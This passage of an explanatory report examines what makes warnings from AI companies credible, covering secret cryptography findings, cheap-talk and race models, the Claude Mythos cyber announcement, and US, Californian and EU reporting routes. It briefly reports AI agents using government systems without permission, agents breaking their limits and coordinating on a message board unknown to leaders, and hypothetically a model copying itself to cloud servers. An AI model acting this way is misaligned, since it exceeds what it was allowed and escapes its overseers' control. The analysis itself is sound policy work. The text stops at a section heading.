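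Readers must also trust whoever confirms the secret evidence. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community sees the NSA as a malicious actor, and asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses. The NSA's confirmation could still carry some weight, because an eavesdropping agency gives up an advantage when it tells everyone to abandon codes it might be able to read. Soghoian would rather have cryptographers briefed and allowed to talk. Companies can arrange this, as the group that reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers shows. But as Soghoian understands it, those who know about the secret findings have sworn not to discuss them, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer is silent because of doubts or because of that promise. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed that it get a "first look" at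 future findings. An agency with that much control over the evidence would be a poor independent check on it.

Discovery by rivals is harder to fake. Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely, and neither gains much by vouching for the other's work, although both benefit when AI looks powerful. Two independent findings of the same weakness would be much stronger evidence than one. But the companies said only that they had "separately found weaknesses". These may be different weaknesses, in which case neither finding confirms the other. The companies are also keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders can't rule out that one had heard what the other was looking at.

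Independent discovery also weakens the case for long secrecy. If two companies found the weaknesses within months of each other, a third could find them too and might not tell anyone. The companies similarly noted that American laboratories are not the only ones.

A warner can also do something expensive that would make no sense if the warning were false. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. This is better evidence than the eight companies' statement of support, which required very little of them. Outsiders can check part of the move, because anyone who connects to a website can see which encryption it offers. The United States also took this kind of action in February 2022, when it moved its embassy out of Kyiv. Such actions show that the warner believes the danger is real, but the warner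 could still be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI also had other reasons to upgrade, including the risk from quantum computers.

A company can also demonstrate a cryptographic attack without revealing how it works. An outsider creates a new key, keeps the secret half and gives the company the public half. If the company sends back the secret half, it has the ability it claims. In July, Anthropic ran a similar test on its own attack against a weakened version of the cipher LEA, choosing random keys and checking that the attack recovered them. The test works only if the company has enough computing power to run the attack, and the December attacks may need too much. If the test succeeded, everyone would also learn which algorithm was broken.

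Predictions let people judge a warner later. The American claims about Ukraine were specific enough for anyone to mark them right or wrong, but the December statements contain almost no claims that can be checked this way. The companies could, for example, have predicted what an attack would cost by 2028 and filed the prediction with NIST. They could also have published a cryptographic hash of their papers, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the text but matches only that exact text. When the papers came out, anyone could have confirmed that the companies had not rewritten them. The hash would not have shown that the papers were correct, so it would not have helped someone deciding in December whether to upgrade.

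A publication date would make the other promises more believable, because a company that must eventually publish its evidence has more reason to be careful. People who report software flaws often give the maker 90 days before they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date, and 90 days would be far too short. The NSA warns that some devices have encryption built into hardware that may be impossible to update, and messages that spies have already recorded will stay vulnerable however quickly everyone upgrades. The companies could still publish in stages, starting with the names of the algorithms, and commit to a date on which they will either release more or explain why they can't. This option is much less useful for biology, because instructions for making a dangerous virus may never become safe to publish, whereas defenders can study a weak algorithm openly once they have replaced it.

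When none of these is enough, the warner can recommend something that makes sense even to people who don't believe the warning. The combined method that the NSA now accepts uses an old and a new algorithm, and an attacker has to defeat both. Someone who suspects the NSA of exaggerating, or of having a secret way into the new standards, loses very little by adopting this method. Organisations also had to replace their old encryption eventually because of quantum computers, so the secret evidence mainly affected how fast they should do it.

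Soghoian fears that going faster would mean repeating the upgrades made before the year 2000 without the years of planning and testing, and that important systems would fail while people were changing them. An organisation that doubts the warning can reasonably begin with easy steps, such as listing where it uses encryption and turning on the combined method where its software already supports it, and leave the riskier replacements until it has tested them. Decision-makers have to trust secret evidence much more when the only useful response is expensive and hard to reverse, such as cancelling the release of a model.

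## Why are warnings from AI companies discounted, and what makes a warner credible?

An AI company that warns of a danger usually stands to gain or lose from the response. Listeners know this, so they may discount the warning even when the company is telling the truth and has kept nothing secret.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new type of model is dangerous. The company that built it knows whether it is, and always warns if so. If the model is harmless, the company still warns 30% of the time, because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals or because "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. In 100 such cases, the regulator would hear, on average, 10 true warnings and 27 false ones, all identically worded. Only 10 of the 37 warnings, or about 27%, would be true, so a regulator who acts only when danger is more likely than not would ignore them all.

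Suppose a company that issues a warning must also hold back its own model for six months. If this cuts the chance of a false alarm from 30% to 3%, the regulator would hear 10 true alarms and about three false ones, so 79% of the warnings would be true. The regulator would then have more reason to believe an honest company's warning, even if its content stayed the same.

### Why costless messages lose detail

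Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it, isn't committed to anything by it, and no one else can verify it. The classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), models an informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. It finds that when the two want different things, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

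A standard version of their model shows why. Suppose a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The regulator wants a response that matches the danger, while the company always wants one 10 points stronger.

1. The company can't credibly give an exact figure. If the regulator believed it, a company facing a danger of 40 would report 50. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, and the company would then add more.
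2. Two vague messages can work. The company says "low" for dangers below 30 and "high" for the rest. The regulator responds at the middle of each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high".
3. The company has no reason to lie about which range applies. At a danger of exactly 30 it wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from either option. Below 30 it prefers the response to "low", and above 30 it prefers the response to "high".

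At most two messages can work when aims differ by 10 points, and the regulator learns nothing when they differ by 25 points or more.

"High" now covers everything from 30 to 100, so the regulator can't tell a moderate danger from a catastrophic one. But if the company wants a response 10 points weaker than the regulator does, "high" covers only 70 to 100. An alarm is therefore much more informative when it comes from someone who would rather play the danger down. AI companies' warnings are hard to interpret because the companies may want to play down the danger to sell the model, or exaggerate it to impress investors and burden rivals.

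Many AI warnings are not pure cheap talk, in which the sender can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. A company that publishes working attack code comes close to the second case, since anyone can run the code. Readers then have to worry about what the company left out.

### Two companies with private alarms

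Rivals have even more reason than regulators to be suspicious. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, describes two competing AI companies, each with a private early-warning system. Each company decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model has a "hysteresis trap", in which both companies fear losing their place in the race and so require too high a level of risk before they act. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action.

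Invented numbers show how such a trap can work. Suppose each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The safety project removes the risk if both companies do it and halves the risk if only one does. Each company loses 10 if they do it together, but a company that does it alone loses 40 because it falls behind.

| If the risk is 60% | Expected loss for each company |
|---|---|
| Both do the project | 10 |
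| Neither does it | 60 |
| Only one does it | 70 for that company, 30 for the other |

Both companies would be far better off acting together, but each prefers waiting (60, where lower is better) to acting alone (70). Acting alone makes sense only if the risk is above 80%. If they had started out cooperating, both would have kept cooperating at any risk above 20%. This dependence on the starting point is called hysteresis. In this example, a warning that raises the estimated risk from 10% to 60% doesn't change what either company does unless each also expects the other to act.

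People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind, but they took fewer risks when the possible private loss was high.

In the ICML model, a company can also damage its own credibility by sharing only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, because its rival may then stop trusting anything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. But a rival that can nearly reproduce a dangerous capability may soon have it too, which would leave little time to act on the warning.

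Better monitoring of rivals does not always help. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes another race model, in which companies that partly trust each other may stop early or race to disaster. If each can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it becomes cheaper to wait for the other to go first, and this can destroy the early stop. Only when detection becomes fast enough does stopping hold again. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.)

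A warning can also do harm because a rival believes it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that can prove it has found a danger. The proof helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the company is ahead, so the rival may speed up. In the model, companies with the most valuable leads therefore stay silent more often.

In Ding's numerical example, with a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of the advanced companies that find a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, but the chance of an accident still falls slightly. A larger reward raises the reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises. If a confidential channel is added to the moderate reward, the rival speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and the chance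 of an accident falls by more than six times as much as with the reward alone.

The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning shows why a warner's rewards matter. If a company gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, and warns even though doing so hurts it in other ways, then it must expect the warning to do more good than harm. We can't infer this if the company also gains publicity or a subsidy.

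### Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's paper opens with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Anthropic gave 11 large partners and more than 40 other organisations access so they could repair their software first.

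Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Anthropic described three flaws that developers had already fixed, one of which had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. For many of these, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, so people could later confirm what it had known in April.

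Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" on a podcast. The charge has some merit, since Anthropic was also introducing a product. It gave its partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 to $125 per million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). But Altman was not a neutral judge, because he runs Anthropic's main competitor.

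The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had less at stake, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and he objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. One reader replied that without those details, Schneier could not know that the claim was false either.

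The best early check came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos with its predecessors. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

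Officials acted before these results were available. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of AI and security companies, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*. On launch day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of major Wall Street banks to tell them about the risk. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell by 5% to 11%.

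Officials responded quickly even though the US government was fighting Anthropic in court. In February the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop doing business with the company after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Officials may have believed the warning partly because Anthropic had briefed them privately. It also helped that telling banks to check their software took little effort.

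### How the Mythos claims have held up

In its May update, Anthropic reported that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read) and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% deserved the high or critical rating.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the Glasswing project. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but the ledger contained only 2,736. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

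| Anthropic's claim | Support | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos is far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting flaws | The institute's tests; Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as with Opus 4.6 | Schneier denied that it was better than other models |
| It had found thousands of high-severity flaws | Reviewers confirmed 1,094 by May; partners reported over 10,000 in their own software | Where both had rated a flaw, Claude called 92% high or critical and the software's maintainers only 51% |
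| Other developers would soon have similar abilities | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat the institute's forecasts, and Astra followed in August | Anthropic gave no date |
| Many more patches would land soon (May) | Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 | Its ledger listed 202 |

Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that about 91% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But those 247 were only 9% of the ledger, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure. It was too early to judge the claim from the ledger, because most of the other findings were still waiting for a maintainer, and rejecting a false report may be quicker than repairing a real flaw.

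The central warning has held up well. Mythos was a large advance, and other companies caught up within months. Anthropic's severity figures have held up less well, and its records are inconsistent. People who called the announcement marketing were probably right that it helped Anthropic commercially, but that doesn't mean the danger was imaginary.

### Employees as warners

Staff at AI companies know more than outsiders and often have something to lose by speaking. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science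 at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Coxon made a sacrifice by giving up his job, so his sincerity is hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong. Hubinger's number is clearer than anything in the companies' own risk documents, but it comes from personal judgement, and nobody can check its accuracy in time for the result to be useful.

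The employees who spoke to Mills in November disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could find a way to control the most advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

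Whether more than two dozen sources is a lot depends on how many people the reporter could have heard from. If two companies had 5,000 employees each and only 1% were deeply worried, there would be 100 potential sources. Anonymous sources also can't build a public record of being right or wrong. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outsider, would show whether the fears were common. The best argument for listening now is that people close to the work may notice trouble before any formal test detects it, as some OpenAI staff did in May 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

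### The charge of regulatory capture

Executives have also asked governments to act. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for advanced AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called it "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control.

The best argument for this charge is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose new rules require tests that cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company could sincerely believe in the danger and still welcome the rules because they hurt its smaller competitors. It would also have helped write the tests and would already know how to pass them.

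Defenders of the executives can answer that a motive doesn't make a claim false. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, it would need testing no matter who benefited from the requirement. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, and a company that only wanted to hurt small rivals would oppose that exemption.

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, instead accuses technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. If that is true, the companies want less regulation than they claim, whereas Sacks thinks they want too much. Both could be partly right if a company favours rules that suit it and fights the rest. A minister can test this by comparing a company's speeches with the bills it has supported, opposed or tried to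 amend.

Some officials reject the request without questioning the motive. Bessent, who had taken the Mythos warning to the banks in April, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. The ICML model describes the same trap among companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a limited AI disaster would not slow a race unless it led governments to change what the racers stood to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for harm.

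### What makes a warner credible

The Mythos case suggests that a record of accurate warnings would help, but nobody seems to have scored AI companies' warnings systematically. A fair score would have to count false alarms as well as successes and misses, since a company that warned about everything would never miss a danger. The warnings would also need dates and probabilities. If two companies each warned of ten dangers and five of each company's warnings came true, a company that had said 90% each time would have a Brier score of 0.41, while one that had said 60% would score 0.26 (lower is better). The ICML paper offers a simplified procedure for scoring early warnings, built on a published safety case about AI scheming.

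Some warnings can't be judged right or wrong. Digital Watch reported that more than nine months after Anthropic added stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, and after a randomised trial, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had not said that the risk was high, so this doesn't prove it wrong. But a company that never makes a claim that could turn out to be false can't show that its judgement is good. It would do well to add some testable predictions, such as the result it expects from the next trial.

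Statements against interest deserve extra weight, as the cheap-talk example showed, but listeners need to judge carefully which statements go against a company's interest. Saying "our model is frighteningly powerful" sounds like a confession but can attract customers and investors, whereas "our model overrates the flaws it finds" has no such appeal. Anthropic published the maintainers' lower ratings and its own withdrawn findings, which gave Garrity the material to criticise it. Publishing them is better evidence of the company's honesty than its original alarm was, although the discrepancies between its records weaken that evidence.

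Companies can also gain trust by publishing reassuring results alongside alarming ones. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos had failed a second simulated attack, on industrial control systems. It also explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill there. Readers who see both the result and this caveat have more reason to believe the institute's alarming results. A company could go further by listing its tests in advance and promising to publish every result, which would make it much harder to publish only the frightening ones.

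Independent reviewers can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme against their developers, and raised substantive new concerns. Rivals can also serve as a check. Four months after Altman dismissed the Mythos warning as marketing, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the same kind of ability.

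## Who should receive the warning, and who must answer it?

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers then withdrew the objection. The commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch had never heard about the engineers' objection.

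The former intelligence officer in The Cipher Brief blamed such failures on the lack of any office with authority to turn warnings into action. The officer would assign that responsibility to a specific job and have decision-makers rehearse their response, as emergency services do. The hardest remedy is for leaders to defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning that proved too cautious. At an AI company, that might mean a chief executive backing the safety team after a delayed model turned out to be harmless.

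Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments also need to know who will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses a dangerous threshold. They suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, then asking which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. In a small pilot, they rated 13 kinds of government action against a range of AI crises and judged that governments could seldom take these actions in time without preparing in advance. The ratings were their own, and they consider them tentative.

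They also point out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The right department could therefore receive a warning about a more distant danger and still not plan for it.

### How close should analysts be to policymakers?

In a 1949 book on strategic intelligence, Kent wrote that analysts must be close enough to policymakers to get guidance, but not so close that they lose their "objectivity and integrity of judgment". Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had worked in intelligence, reviewed the book that year and thought Kent's analysts would still be too remote from policymakers. He wanted analysts to help elected leaders see which events the leaders could influence.

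The quarrel over whether the 1990 Yugoslavia estimate should have offered options was partly a repeat of this.

Good evidence supports Kent's fear. In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam insisted on an estimate of enemy strength below 300,000, while the government was telling the public that it was winning. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the true figure was about twice that. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, accepted the military's count. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis for much of the 1980s, pushed analysts to work more closely with policymakers. When he was nominated to lead the agency in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting work on the Soviet Union. He denied it.

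But distance also has disadvantages. Meyer found that the most effective warners tended to know the decision-makers personally, and a stranger's report is easy to leave unread.

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate contact with decision-makers from control by them. An analyst can talk to a minister every day and stay honest, provided the minister can't edit the findings, block their publication or fire the analyst over them. That analyst may be more independent than one who never meets the minister but depends on the minister's office for a budget.

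### A post just for warning

The United States created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in the late 1970s, after being surprised by the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Charles Allen held the post in July 1990, when Iraqi troops were gathering near Kuwait. On 25 July he put the chance of Iraqi military action at better than 60%, and on 1 August he warned that an attack was imminent. Iraq invaded the next day. Many senior officials had preferred to believe Arab leaders, who told them Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Allen's warning was specific, included a number and reached the White House, but his post gave him no power to make anyone respond.

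In 2011 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, abolished the post and left warning to the other national intelligence officers, who each cover a region or subject. This is defensible because a regional expert knows more about the country in question, and someone whose whole job is warning has a motive to find things to warn about. But experts can also share a comfortable belief, as the veteran Yugoslavia experts did, and people can easily neglect a duty that belongs to everyone. AI companies face the same choice between having a separate safety team and making every team responsible for safety.

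### Where an AI warning can go

As of December 2026, people can warn about an AI model through several routes. These routes differ most in whether they cover a danger that someone only suspects.

| Route | What companies report | Does it cover suspected dangers? | Who receives it | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, a voluntary pact | Findings of safety teams and auditors | Yes, if the team treats one as an "issue" | A committee of the company's board | The committee |
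| Super Intelligence Force, a US task force | Incidents | No | The government and those affected | The company, by repairing the harm |
| CAISSI, the US testing centre | Nothing compulsory; it tests models that companies share | Yes, if tests point to one | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Nobody in particular |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing compulsory; it tests models that companies share | Yes, if tests point to one | The developer and the British government | Nobody in particular |
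| SB 53, a California law | Serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | Partly | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The office must review incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents and a risk report on each model | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission may act but need not |

Inside a company, a warning usually has to pass through several layers of managers. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 lets the board reverse company leaders' decisions about safeguards, but this works only if the board hears about the problem. In the Hugging Face case, even the leaders handling the incident had not heard about the agents' message board.

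The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI) should make the route to the board more regular. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor who checks them as well.
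4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they identify.

None of the layers involves telling a government. There is also no standard of evidence, so a team that "cannot rule out" a danger must decide for itself whether to report it. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

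The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Much of this route is still a plan, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

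### Washington's rules cover incidents

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. On 9 October the task force's leaders said that companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

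The demand came after Anthropic reported that its models had used government and other systems without permission. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, about five months after the May application. A duty to report incidents can't produce a warning until the company has noticed an incident, and it doesn't apply to a tester who thinks a model might do something like this next month. The mechanism the United States has proposed to China is also for incidents, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

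The government is more likely to hear about suspected dangers if it reviews models before release. Trump was due to sign an order in May that would have asked companies to submit their models, but he scrapped it hours beforehand. In June he signed a similar one with a shorter review period (Easterly, 2026, *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*). The resulting framework is voluntary, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish it or its thresholds. Some secrecy may be justified, because a list of thresholds could show an adversary what worries the government. But outsiders can't tell which test results would require a response, or whether officials have ignored such a result.

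### CAISSI and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American government's main tester of AI models. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. It described CAISSI as weak, with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

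Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the testing centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kent and Kendall had a similar dispute about how close intelligence analysts should be to policymakers.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

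An earlier account came from the news site The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed its report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The order of events suggests that the White House may have stopped them, but doesn't prove it. Neither account gives an example of anyone changing a finding.

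The lack of publication matters more than the new reporting line. When staff report only to the White House and publish nothing, a president's aide can suppress their results. If CAISSI published its results or showed them to a congressional committee, the aide could still read them first but couldn't suppress them.

The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department and depends on companies agreeing to share their models. The government set it up without legal power to demand a model or block a release. Its main protection is that it publishes a good deal, including awkward results such as Astra's attacks in simulated hacking exercises. It can warn a developer and ministers about a danger it only suspects, but neither has a set duty to reply.

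### Legal duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, accesses or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and people die or suffer injury
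- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and people die or suffer injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last can apply before anyone gets hurt. It arguably didn't cover OpenAI's agents in May 2026, because they broke their limits without obviously deceiving anyone.

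SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can learn of a suspected danger this way before a model is released, but the company writes the summary and the office doesn't have to act on it.

The European Union has gone further. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, explaining the risks and why they consider them acceptable. They also agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the AI Act has let the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, make a company restrict or withdraw it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns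 for AI safety, wants the American government to have a similar power. Voluntary frameworks "are not enough", he said in a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026).

The AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which is very close to a formal warning, if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They have to give their facts and reasons, but they don't need proof. The Commission can then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

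### Easterly's weekly council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a different arrangement in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026). She wants the federal government to convene a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the main AI companies and top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including intelligence about foreign models, and ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind these signals is and what to do now if it is true.

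Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official, who would have to decide what to do next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says none of this needs a new agency or law. Her old agency ran a similar partnership in which rival companies shared information about threats, but she admits that it lacked a regular schedule and a way to force decisions.

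The proposal deals well with the problem that nobody is responsible for responding to warnings. It would also help people pool evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to in July. But the council could discuss only what its members knew, so a weekly meeting in Washington wouldn't help if a warning were blocked inside a company. And without a new law, the official could order government agencies to act but might only be able to ask a company to stop.

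The council's central question could also make dangers seem greater than they are. Friedman found that officials tend to believe whichever possibility they are asked about, and this question covers only the worst one. If the council produced one frightening story a week and one in 50 were true, the official would hear about 50 false alarms a year, and might soon treat the assessments the way Israeli generals treated Elazar after the false alarm of May 1973. It would help to ask for the most likely harmless explanation too, and to estimate how likely each is.

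Easterly's council would also let competitors hear each other's warnings, which the confidential channel in Ding's model prevented. Officials could reduce this problem by hearing each company separately and bringing them all together only to discuss what they had in common.

A single channel can also suppress a warning. On 1 and 3 October 1973 Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that Egypt's exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass the reports on, and Israel's leaders learned of them only after the war. The White House official in Easterly's plan would be a similar bottleneck and would have political reasons to prefer some answers, since the administration wants to stay ahead of China. The plan could require the official to record a reason for rejecting each recommendation and give any council member who disagreed the right to send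 a dissent to the intelligence committees in Congress. Both rules would slow the process a little but make it harder for one person to suppress a warning.

### When an employee goes around the channel

Employees who think a warning has stalled need to be able to take it elsewhere without losing their jobs. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who take a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules.

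A standard of reasonable belief matters because most people in this position can't be sure. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the law protected only people who turned out to be right, the tester would have an 80% chance of being unprotected, and would probably keep quiet. Under SB 53, the tester would need good grounds for thinking the danger exists, and a 20% chance of helping with a weapon might well count as a substantial danger. The law doesn't name a probability, so a court may eventually have to decide.

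The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must give the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and report the concerns and the company's responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. Of the routes described here, this comes closest to giving a person with a suspicion the right to an answer.

The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on more general laws. It leaves out contractors, although outside testers are often the ones with doubts. The attorney general also doesn't have to act on what an employee reports.

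European whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects people who are reasonably mistaken. But it concerns law-breaking, so it might not help someone whose company built something dangerous without breaking any rules. British law is broader here because it can protect any worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and reports it in the public interest.

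These laws protect honest mistakes, so they will protect some false alarms, which may worry people who think AI dangers are inflated. But SB 53 requires that a danger be specific, which should filter out general dread. An employee who says only that the company is gambling with people's lives might not qualify. One who reports that a model passed three of the company's four biology tests, and that managers then dropped the planned safeguards, would have a much better case, and the attorney general could check those claims.

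## How sure must a decision-maker be before acting?

A decision-maker who receives a warning has to decide whether a 2% or a 20% chance of disaster is enough to justify acting. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which is to compare the cost of acting with the loss it would avoid.

### The cost-loss rule

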